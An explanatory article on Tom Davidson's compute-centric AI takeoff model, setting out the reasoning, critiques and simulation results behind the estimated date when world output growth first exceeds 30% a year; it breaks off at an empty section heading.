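# When world output growth passes 30% a year in Tom Davidson's AI takeoff model

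## What the date measures and the 2021 report behind the 30% threshold

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation in which artificial intelligence and the world economy speed up each other's development. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and the research group Epoch wrote the code. The simulation tracks gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. If AI advances far enough in a run, GWP growth passes 30% a year, and the 30% date is the first moment this happens. In the model's central results, that date is about 2041, based on a short calculation from Davidson's published tables. The real economy would probably get there later, because the model ignores the delay between building an AI system and putting it to use.

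Gross world product (GWP) has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double in a little over two and a half years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates the difference with past technological changes sped up tenfold. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, which would have taken seven years at that pace. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

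*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) lists 30% growth among the milestones its model can predict. The model bases this prediction on the automation of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Plumbers, for example, do cognitive tasks when they look at a leak, choose a fix and decide where to move their hand next. The model weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if firms would profit from the necessary changes to software and working practices and could finish them within a year. Full automation is the point at which AI could readily do every cognitive task and there is enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing them. The model's median year for full automation is 2043.

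AI moves along this scale, becoming able to do a larger share of tasks, as more effective compute goes into training it. Effective compute is the number of operations a computer performs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If 2025 algorithms get ten times as much out of each operation as 2020 algorithms did, each operation counts as ten.

### Capability and economic impact

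Full automation in this sense describes what AI *could* do, while the 30% date describes what happens to the economy. Davidson keeps these apart in the full *Takeoff speeds report* because they can diverge in either direction. Regulators might keep very capable systems out of most industries for decades. Or the barriers to adoption might shrink as AI improves, and the economic effect would then arrive suddenly.

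Davidson has "greater trust" in the model's forecasts of capability than in its forecasts of economic impact. Forecasting impact takes all the assumptions needed to forecast capability, plus others about how much regulation and shortages of machines and manual labour hold back output, and how much tedious work it takes to fit AI into a business. GWP growth is a measure of impact, so the 30% date is among the model's less reliable outputs. However, growth is easier to observe than capability, because statistical offices publish GDP, while nobody has a good way to observe what share of cognitive tasks AI could do.

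In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but that its actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Use will lag because new technologies usually need decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms with something to lose will resist, and people will be wary of handing over decisions even to systems they have reason to think safe. Davidson is not confident of this, because AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman ones all at once. The ten-year figure is a judgement made outside the model. The model itself contains no such lag, so Davidson warns that its GWP figures are probably too high.

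### The question in 2021

The 30% threshold predates the model. It comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year. Davidson investigated whether this would occur by 2100 because a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated the chance of AI that pushes world growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If economics gave strong grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, Cotra's estimates had to be far too high.

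The historical record supports two different extrapolations. Income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years and shows no sign of speeding up. Growth in world output, however, has sped up over the past 10,000 years. In the data Davidson used, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Naively extending this second trend gives 30% growth within a few decades.

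Davidson's explanation tries to account for both. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Unlike other inputs, an idea can be used by any number of people at the same time. Doubling the farms and the farmers doubles output, and doubling the stock of know-how as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns, and it can make growth accelerate when society reinvests part of its output in more inputs. In the simplest case, output is K^α, where K is the stock of inputs, and society reinvests a fixed share s of output. K then grows at the rate s × K^(α−1), which falls as K gets larger if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1.

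The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output made them wealthier but no longer increased the population, so labour stopped growing with output. Capital and technology still grew with it, but by themselves they do not bring increasing returns strong enough to keep growth accelerating, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate.

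AI that can replace workers would restore the feedback loop, because society could again turn output into labour, this time by building more AI systems. More ideas would lead to more output, more output would lead to more AI, and more AI would lead to more ideas. Davidson also found explosive growth in most of the models that economists built to explain twentieth-century growth, provided that capital can replace labour easily enough. The AI would need to be capable enough to speed up automation across a very wide range of work in production, research and the rollout of new technology.

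The historical half of this argument is the weaker one. Davidson's best independent evidence for the loop is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matches their ranking by starting population, which is suggestive but gives only five data points. Data on GWP before 1500 are so poor that the growth rate may have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1600 and then risen once, around the industrial revolution. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a pattern like this, which gives less reason to expect AI to set off another acceleration.

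### Davidson's odds, and the doubts behind them

In the main text of the 2021 report, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that explosive growth follows if it does. In an appendix, he gives a higher estimate of about 30%. He starts with a 45% chance that by 2080 there is AI able to do anything a top remote worker can. Given such AI, he sees an 80% chance that it tends to produce explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents this. These multiply to 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%. Davidson adds that on another day he might have answered as low as 15% or as high as 60%. In the same appendix, he gives a higher probability, about 40%, to growth falling to the bottom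 of its recent range or below.

The event in that appendix is also more demanding, because it requires output per person to grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years. The 30% date marks only the first time growth passes 30%.

There were several reasons to doubt these numbers. If even one essential task isn't automated, it can limit the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. Regulation, mining, transport and physical experiments may also limit how fast output can grow. In a survey of growth experts, every respondent was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, up to 2100. Davidson replied that the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. Research also yields less per researcher than it used to. Davidson thought this less of a problem, because the growth models already allow for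 it and still produce explosive growth, at plausible settings, once AI can replace workers.

The economist William Nordhaus looked in US data for signs of an approaching take-off, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards one, and the other two showed movement so slow that extrapolation gives a date around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come by 2040, and as much weaker evidence about later decades. Two years later he published the model, whose date of 2041 falls just after the period in which he had thought explosive growth unlikely.

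### Roodman's extrapolation

By 2021, David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, had already fitted a growth equation to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The equation gave a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

Davidson thought this too aggressive. The equation behaves as though extra output still produced extra people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. AI might make something similar true again, but the equation doesn't include AI, so it can't be used to predict when. It also fits the recent past badly. Even with data up to 2019, its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the actual rate of the preceding two decades. This is because it ties growth to the size of the economy and doesn't directly account for how fast the economy has recently grown. The error greatly affects the predicted date. Going from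 2% growth, the pace of the leading economies, to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%. So the equation starts about halfway to explosive growth and skips the slower half.

Davidson built a variant that starts from observed growth. It divides history into periods in which GWP rose by a factor of 1.6, calculates how much growth sped up or slowed down from each period to the next, and projects future growth by drawing at random from those changes. A second version gives older periods less weight.

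| Projection from long-run GWP | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Davidson's variant | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
| Davidson's variant, older data discounted | 2036 | 2093 | none (15% chance of never) |

The early dates barely change, but the median moves four or five decades later. Davidson suspected that the variant overcorrects, and was inclined to trust something between it and Roodman's equation, provided that AI able to replace workers arrives. Roodman's 2043 is also the Full Takeoff Model's median year for full automation. The match is better read as coincidence than as corroboration, because Roodman's date comes from estimates of ancient output with no AI in them, while the model's comes from assumptions about computing, research and spending.

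### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the 2021 report, praising its clarity and balance but judging 30% growth very unlikely. He had written the paper behind the objection about essential tasks, with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a precedent. Davidson had pointed to the tenfold rise in growth from 0.3% to 3% as a reason not to dismiss another tenfold rise. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03%, the precedent is a hundredfold rise, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. It is more certain that growth rose by about three percentage points, and reaching 30% would take another 27. Davidson accepted some of this, but noted that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3%.

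Jones also described what 30% growth would involve. After 25 years people would be about 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700), whereas Americans today have only about 100 times the income a person needs to survive. Equipment would become obsolete faster than it has in any economy, and its owners and the workers trained to use it would ask their governments for protection. Davidson agreed that politics could delay this growth significantly, but argued that if a single region allowed the use of AI, its output would grow until other regions copied it or it made up most of the world economy.

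The hardest point to settle is whether bottlenecks would hold back growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester, but such feats have a modest effect on GDP because corn became cheap and farming shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet growth in the wider economy has not accelerated. Jones argued that self-driving cars would save on drivers, but that having more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Davidson answered that expert advice in medicine, law or teaching is scarce enough for output to rise a long way before its price collapses. He also suggested that AI could raise everyone to the consumption of today's rich, a hundredfold increase that would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones was unpersuaded. He said that poor countries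 mostly fail to use existing technology, often because of how they are governed, and that it is unclear how AI would fix that.

Jones and Davidson each calculated how much income would rise if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones got a 50% rise. Davidson got a fourfold increase, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson's formula gives Jones's answer if the elasticity is about 0.37. Neither produced evidence that settles which is right. A 50% gain is enough for about a year and a half of growth at 30% a year, and a fourfold gain is enough for a little over five years. Jones granted that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than 30% growth without end. Much of the review's criticism is of sustained 30% growth, but the date requires only that growth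 pass 30% once.

### From whether to when

In 2021 Davidson took the arrival date of AI from other people's forecasts and asked what would follow. For explosive growth by 2100, the report's appendix required AI by 2080, which left 20 years for growth to build up, though Davidson thought a few years would be enough. The 2023 model simulates both the development of AI and the growth that results, so it gives a date, whereas the 2021 report could give only a probability. It also reverses the order of events. In its central results, partial automation alone pushes growth past 30% about two years before full automation. This happens even though the model omits AI's contribution to research in general, the part of the feedback loop that the 2021 argument relied on most.

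## How the model turns AI automation into faster growth of world output

The Full Takeoff Model moves forward in small time steps. Each step begins with the largest AI training run that developers can carry out, and the size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for chips and research. AI also does some of that research, so chips and algorithms improve faster. The next training run is then larger and automates more tasks.

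### One turn of the loop

The effective compute in a training run is the money spent on computing, multiplied by the operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's summary report for Open Philanthropy, a run of 1e32 effective operations (a 1 followed by 32 zeros) produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 1e36 produces AI that can do all of them. Between those points, each tenfold increase adds more tasks than the one before. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in sufficient numbers to replace the people doing it, but this rarely causes a delay. On Davidson's best guesses, by the time developers can train AI that does every task, the world's computers could run about ten trillion copies of it.

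In the model, research spending grows at roughly its recent pace until AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks (a footnote gives 3%). Investors then see what AI could earn, a point called "wake-up". After wake-up, the inputs to chip research (people and equipment) grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the workforce in algorithm research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run's share of the world's computing capacity triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years.

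Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has produced about five doublings in the computing a dollar buys, while Davidson assumes only 1.25 doublings in efficiency for each doubling of spending on algorithms. But cumulative spending responds slowly to faster growth in annual spending. If annual spending on chip research goes from growing 5% a year to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. Having AI do the research makes a larger difference. In Davidson's simulations, automation cuts the time AI takes to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

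The model also makes spending on computing grow faster when the wider economy does. If AI raises GWP growth from 3% to 7%, the growth rate of spending on computing also rises by four percentage points. Davidson considers this cautious, because an economy short of chips would probably use an unusually large share of its new AI labour to make them.

Epoch's mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, sets out the model's three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs. One covers goods and services, one covers chip research, and one covers algorithm research. Their results determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with. The number of workers and the general level of technology, however, follow preset paths that AI does not affect.

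### The production function and the 60% threshold

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simplified production function to show how automation affects GWP:

Y = K^0.5 · L^(0.5(1−f)) · C^(0.5f)

Y is GWP, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI in production, and f is the share of cognitive tasks automated. Each exponent measures how strongly its input affects output, so doubling an input with an exponent of 0.5 raises output by about 41%. Capital's exponent stays at 0.5. Cognitive work has the other 0.5, which shifts from human labour to AI compute as f rises from 0 to 1.

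Growth speeds up because AI replaces a slow-growing input with a fast-growing one. Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026) find the same process in the history of the US economy. Within individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's, and they conclude that automation helps mainly by shifting tasks to the input that improves faster. This supports the mechanism, but not its size in Davidson's model, where compute grows by roughly 100% a year.

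In the formula, AI adds 0.5 · f · g(C) to growth, where f is the fraction of cognitive tasks AI does and g(C) is the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows 100% a year, this contribution reaches 30% once AI does 60% of cognitive tasks, so Davidson gets explosive growth well before full automation. At full automation the formula yields 50%, but the report gives 63% without explaining the difference.

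The threshold depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute grows by 50% a year, AI adds only 25 percentage points to output growth, even when it does every task. The calculation uses continuous growth rates, which compound at every moment, and 30% a year is 26% as a continuous rate. Making this conversion, which Davidson doesn't do, would lower the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.52. With continuous rates, 100% growth in compute means multiplying it by 2.7 each year, rather than doubling it.

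| Continuous growth of effective compute | Multiple per year | f needed for 30% continuous growth | f needed for 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 69% | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 150% | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Only the 0.60 is Davidson's own figure. The others come from putting different growth rates into the same formula, and all of them include only AI's contribution. Growth from other sources, currently about 3% a year, would lower each threshold slightly. If compute grows by 50%, this extra growth might be just enough to raise a fully automated economy's growth above 30% a year.

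100% is probably too low for the later stages of automation. Davidson estimates that rising human investment alone would multiply the effective compute in the largest training run by about 2.5 a year, even after the run's share of the world's chips stops rising. AI would add to this by speeding up research. Cognitive work has a weight of 1 in algorithm research and 0.7 in chip research, compared with 0.5 in GWP, so automation has more effect on research than on output. Davidson calculates that AI becomes a bigger source of growth than rising human effort once it has automated about 25% of tasks in both kinds of research, but not until about 45% in chip production. Compute should therefore already be growing unusually fast when AI has automated 60% of tasks.

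The weight of 0.5 on cognitive work has the opposite effect. All labour, including physical work, receives about half of world income, and Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that 0.5 is too high for cognitive labour alone. He chose it with the chip industry in mind, where the weight matters for AI progress. A weight of 0.4 would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, and at 0.3 growth would reach 30% only with full automation. The model also omits manual labour. Every task is either cognitive or done by machines, so the model has no separate process by which robots take over physical work.

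### Bottlenecks and the capital ceiling

The simplified function overstates how much AI automation raises output, because it assumes that automated tasks keep the same share of the economy's income however plentiful their output becomes. In practice, when something becomes cheap to produce, its price falls and people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still scarce. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it helps explain why health care and education have taken a growing share of spending.

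If AI multiplied the supply of therapy by 100, the price would fall, and the value of the therapy industry would rise by much less than 100 times. The tasks that AI still can't do would become the bottlenecks. A reader suggested to Davidson that a model without this effect would make AI's impact arrive too quickly, and Davidson replied that the full version of his model includes it.

The full version uses the same elasticity of two thirds as Davidson's exchange with Benjamin Jones. Leaving capital aside for now, suppose AI automates half of all tasks. Workers move to the other half, where there are now twice as many people per task. AI produces at least as much per task as they do, so total output at least doubles. AI can produce more than that, but its output is a poor substitute for the work people still do, so even unlimited AI raises the total by only another factor of four. Automating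 half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. For any share x, the range runs from 1/(1−x) to 1/(1−x)^3.

| Share of tasks automated | Lowest multiple of output | Highest multiple of output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 16 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The 60% row comes from applying Davidson's formula to the threshold from the simplified version. Where output falls within each range depends on how many AI systems are at work.

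Capital lowers these multiples because, in the full model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, with no additional capital, would raise GWP about sixfold. A footnote in the full report gives a limit of about fourfold, which follows from an elasticity of two thirds if capital initially receives half of income.

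Chip research has a much higher ceiling, at about 100 times its present pace. Davidson arrived at this difference by imagining billions of copies of the smartest minds running at 100 times normal speed. They could speed up research enormously, but with today's technology they couldn't increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much. The intuition is reasonable, but the evidence behind the numbers is thin, and Davidson describes that evidence as only weakly relevant.

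### How a rise in output becomes a growth rate

Whether a sixfold rise in output means explosive growth depends on how long it takes. Growth would average about 43% a year if the rise took five years and about 20% if it took ten. To average 30%, the rise would have to happen in a little under seven years. If output rose only fourfold, the lower ceiling, growth would average 32% a year over five years and 15% over ten. These figures are only illustrative because they hold capital fixed. Growth would also be uneven, so it could pass 30% in one year even if the average stayed below that.

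Automation raises annual growth more when it happens faster. Automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold rise works out to about 26% a year over ten years, but less than 1% a year over 300 years. Davidson points to the slow pace of past automation in reply to a common objection to the model, which is that machines have arguably taken over more than 70% of the work people did in 1700, yet growth never came close to 30% a year.

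Capital grows in the model because society reinvests part of its higher output in machines and buildings. At first this adds to the surge. But as cognitive work becomes abundant, each addition to it raises output less, and the shortage of capital holds back GWP. Output and investment then level off. Growth eventually picks up again as technology improves, but the model takes many decades to reach the point where the stock of capital doubles every year. Davidson finds this unrealistically slow, and expects that billions of AI systems could much sooner design robot factories able to copy themselves within a year. The date when growth passes 30% depends mostly on the first surge, and could come decades later if that surge is too weak or too gradual.

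People disagree about how fast capital can grow. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an online post, argues that complex equipment such as MRI scanners is expensive mainly because makers spread a lot of skilled labour over a few units. If skilled labour were free, much of that cost would disappear. The post also points out that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy running entirely on solar power couldn't grow by more than 100% a year without using electricity more sparingly, but that limit is far above 30%.

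This is a good argument that energy need not prevent explosive growth, but it is less informative about how long it takes to build factories and open mines. In a comment on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a reader argues that rapid production of new kinds of robot would cause shortages of things that had never been scarce before. The reader expects these shortages to be temporary, but a few years of scarcity might spread out the surge enough to keep growth below the 30% threshold.

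### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the delay between building AI and using it. Including this delay would push the 30% date back, but its length would vary across the economy. Davidson expects it to be short in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't depend on public trust. These sectors could therefore keep producing better AI while most of the economy was still adapting to earlier versions. Davidson also expects weaker AI to face longer delays than stronger AI. Growth might then pass 30% later than in the model, but more abruptly.

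The model also has no unemployment until AI can do every task. When AI automates 20% of tasks, everyone who was doing them moves instantly to the other 80%. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic for a system that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving, though it is more realistic for one that takes over part of a programmer's job. He thinks the error matters less for AI research than for the general economy, which is what GWP measures. The lower end of the output range, 1/(1−x), depends entirely on displaced workers moving to other tasks. If they move slowly, that gain is delayed, and so is the date when growth passes 30%.

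The reader who raised the Baumol effect also asked whether falling prices might weaken firms' incentive to invest in further automation. Davidson agreed that the treatment of incentives is a significant weakness, because spending in the model rises after wake-up whether or not it is profitable. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, which would delay the date when growth passes 30%. Strong incentives could also bring that date forward. Davidson worries that the model understates spending on chip research, which might jump at wake-up instead of just growing faster. *GATE* (2025), a later model, also links economic growth to investment in AI.

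The model's last major omission makes its date for 30% growth too late. The 2021 feedback loop included ideas from every field, but the 2023 model keeps the loop only for chips and algorithms. In that model, AI can help make medicines or build houses, but it has no effect on how fast researchers discover better ways of doing either.

Davidson expects that adding general research to the model would speed up growth, though perhaps not by much at first. Doubling all the inputs to production doubles output immediately, but doubling research effort only doubles the rate of discovery. Davidson also cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research brings only about a third of a doubling in productivity across the economy. Doubling productivity would therefore take seven times as much additional research as people have done so far. But Davidson thinks research could matter sooner, because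 people may want new products more than larger quantities of existing ones, and because research may be easier to automate than the supply of goods and services, which faces more regulation and public resistance.

Adding research doesn't guarantee explosive growth either. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which automates the production of both goods and ideas, tasks that remain hard to automate still restrain growth. The omission probably matters more for what happens after the 30% date than for the date itself. In Davidson's 2023 model, growth can pass 30% because cognitive work is cheap, then slow down for lack of capital. The 2021 mechanism could keep growth accelerating.

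## What the simulations imply for the date, and what moves it

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, so Epoch ran it 10,000 times with different values. For each input, Davidson had chosen a best guess, a value that makes takeoff slower and a value that makes it faster. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.) Half of the sampled values fell between the slow value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the fast value. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* recommends the results as a good summary of the most plausible scenarios under the model.

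Davidson treated the training requirement differently from the other inputs. This is the effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task. He took its distribution from Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which rests on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and raised her figures tenfold because full automation is a higher bar than the one Cotra used. Some combinations of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on chips and algorithms. In those cases Epoch kept the training requirement and drew the other inputs again.

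| Percentile | AI can automate 20% of tasks | Full automation | Years for GWP growth to rise from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.7 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.0 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.4 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 6.6 |
| 90th | 2088.2 | after 2100 | 12.2 |

Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of runs, but the dates in the middle 60% of runs range from 2033 to 2070. Davidson thinks he may have made extreme dates too common by linking the inputs too tightly, so that a run with fast growth in one kind of AI spending usually has fast growth in the others. But no input can leave the range he set for it, which makes extreme dates too rare.

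### Deriving the 30% date

Neither Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy nor the website's table of Monte Carlo results gives a date for 30% growth. The summary does give the median time world output takes to double at several points before full automation, which can be converted into growth rates.

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of GWP, in years | Equivalent annual growth |
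|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

The doubling times are Davidson's, and the growth rates follow from them. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in 2.64 years. Interpolating between the rows for five-year and two-year doubling times puts 30% growth 2.1 to 2.2 years before full automation. Subtracting this from the full-automation date of 2043.3 gives early 2041.

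The estimate that growth passes 30% about two years before full automation is more reliable than the date calculated from it. When the median doubling time is 2.64 years, half of the runs are growing faster than 30% a year and half more slowly, so the median lead should be close to two years. Subtracting that lead from the median date of full automation is riskier, because the two medians come from different runs. For example, the median dates for 20% automation and full automation are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. This is partly because Davidson calculates takeoff only from runs that reach full automation by 2100. Leaving out the other runs would also move the median date for full automation to about 2041 and the 30% date to about 2039.

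A rougher estimate doesn't require the subtraction. In most runs, growth should pass 30% after AI can automate 20% of tasks but before it can automate all of them. The median date for passing 30% should therefore fall between the median dates for those two milestones, 2038 and 2043.

The lead also varies widely between runs. In a tenth of them, growth rises from 5% to 20% in about eight months or less, and in another tenth it takes more than 12 years. Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, include an aggressive case with a half-year takeoff and a conservative one with a 16-year takeoff. With a half-year takeoff, growth might pass 30% only weeks before full automation, or even after it. Fast takeoffs are more common in runs where AI is easy to develop, so subtracting two years from the 10th percentile for full automation, 2029.6,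 would give too early a date for 30% growth.

The model omits deployment delays, which probably makes these growth rates too high as well. Davidson partly corrected for this by choosing a narrower range of difficulty between 20% and full automation, reasoning that practical obstacles hold back weaker AI most. A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this can shorten takeoff by the right amount and still get its course wrong. Runaway growth requires the delay between invention and use to shrink towards zero, and the reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that it would or to model the delays directly.

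### The training requirement and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson ranks the training requirement as the most important factor for takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. This gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson compared three combinations with the dates from Cotra's method.

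| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Full automation in Davidson's model | Cotra's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 1,000 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 1e36 | 10,000 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 1e39 | 1,000,000 | 2050 | 2062 |

If training AI takes a million times more compute, full automation is delayed by only 12 years, against 19 with Cotra's method. The higher requirement also widens the gap between partial and full automation, so AI starts to speed up research long before it can do everything. A wider gap lengthens takeoff, so a two-year lead is unlikely to be right for all three rows.

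Epoch also repeated the 10,000 runs with a much lower median training requirement, about 1e31. The median date for full automation became almost a decade earlier, 2033.7, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. If the time between growth passing 30% and full automation shrinks in the same proportion, to a little over a year, growth passes 30% in 2032.

Narrowing the gap alone makes takeoff faster but full automation later. Suppose full automation requires 1e36 operations. With a gap of 10,000, AI can do 20% of tasks once a training run reaches 1e32. With a gap of 100, it can't do so until a run reaches 1e34. Developers must therefore scale training runs from 1e32 to 1e34 with little help from AI, and investors start ramping up spending later. The last hundredfold increase then happens quickly, partly because developers can still give a single training run a much larger share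 of the world's chips.

A narrower gap delays 30% growth even more than it delays full automation. In the simplified production function, growth reaches 30% when AI does about 60% of tasks. AI that can do 60% of tasks needs about 70 times less training than full automation if the gap is 10,000, but only 8 times less if the gap is 100 (interpolating between the values in the model's code). The narrower gap therefore leaves less time between 30% growth and full automation.

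The evidence on the size of the gap is weak. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He infers a gap of roughly 100,000 from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models whose training runs differed about 300-fold, and a gap of about 100 from the relation between brain size and IQ in people. The reviewer thinks much of this evidence is barely relevant, because the gap depends on how much harder some jobs are for AI than others, which is hard to infer from progress within one skill. Several of the estimates are also minimums, so the reviewer would take the largest rather than a middle value. If that is right, the gap is wider than Davidson assumes. With the training requirement unchanged, takeoff would be slower but explosive growth would start sooner.

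That conclusion holds only if nothing else changes. A critic who read the model's code pointed out that the reasons for a slow takeoff may also be reasons for late AI. If firms struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, human researchers may also be harder to replace, and giving AI more time to think may not be worthwhile. The critic widened the gap, made research tasks harder to substitute for one another and switched off the option of giving AI more time to think. With these changes, takeoff was slower and full automation came later, even though the training requirement was the same.

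### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Davidson assumed that algorithms for AI that can do everything would double in efficiency every two and a half years. Most measurements in particular fields suggest a doubling every one to two years, but he expected progress towards this more general AI to be slower. He estimated that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, finds that algorithmic progress was the assumption both Cotra and Davidson got most wrong. They had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch later estimated a threefold improvement every year.

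Letting AI think for longer has a similar effect. OpenAI found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers could therefore train a system that falls short of full automation and make up the difference by using more computing power when they run it. Davidson imagines that their training run is 100 times too small for full automation, but that they have enough computing power to run 100 billion copies of a fully capable AI. Using that power for longer thinking might produce the work of a billion such copies, which is still far more labour than AI research has today. He guesses that longer thinking could cut the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In his best-guess scenario, this brings full automation forward by about five years.

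This probably explains why people quote two dates for that scenario. Davidson's comparison with Cotra gives 2044, while users of the online version report 2040. The reviewer wanted the option switched on by default because the results are so sensitive to it and developers are so likely to use it.

### Kokotajlo's settings and Crox's update

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Davidson's post introducing the model, recommends changing three inputs. He lowers the training requirement from 1e36 to 3e29, which is about 100,000 times the largest training run Davidson mentions. He narrows the gap from 10,000 to 100, because an easier goal leaves less room for a wide gap. He also doubles the returns to spending on algorithms from 1.25 to 2.5, a figure he considers closer to the evidence and that Davidson had deliberately halved.

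With these settings, AI can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Growth would pass 30% at around the same time, since a gap of 100 leaves little room for it to do so much earlier. Kokotajlo noted that the result matched a story he had written about the near future almost two years earlier. The match shows that the model can reproduce his view, but it isn't independent evidence for that view, because he chose the inputs with it in mind.

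John Crox tried to base new settings on data instead. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), he started from the online version's date of 2040 for full automation and made two changes. First, he used Epoch's newer figures, which had the effective compute in the largest training runs growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. This change alone moved the date to late 2034. Second, he estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked up from the size of those systems to a training requirement of 2e32, about 5,000 times below Davidson's. This change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown as training runs become too expensive, Crox arrived at an average date of 2030.

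The 2.5% figure is a judgement that Crox says is hard to ground in evidence. It matters less than one might expect, because starting from 1% raises the training requirement only to 5e32. A more serious problem for the 30% date is that Crox measured progress in AI research, which may be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, a possibility Davidson's own simulations allow for. If so, Crox's date could be about right for research and too early for GWP. Taken at face value, an average of 2030 would put 30% growth in 2028 or 2029, not counting any delay in putting AI to use.

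### How the model spreads out difficulty

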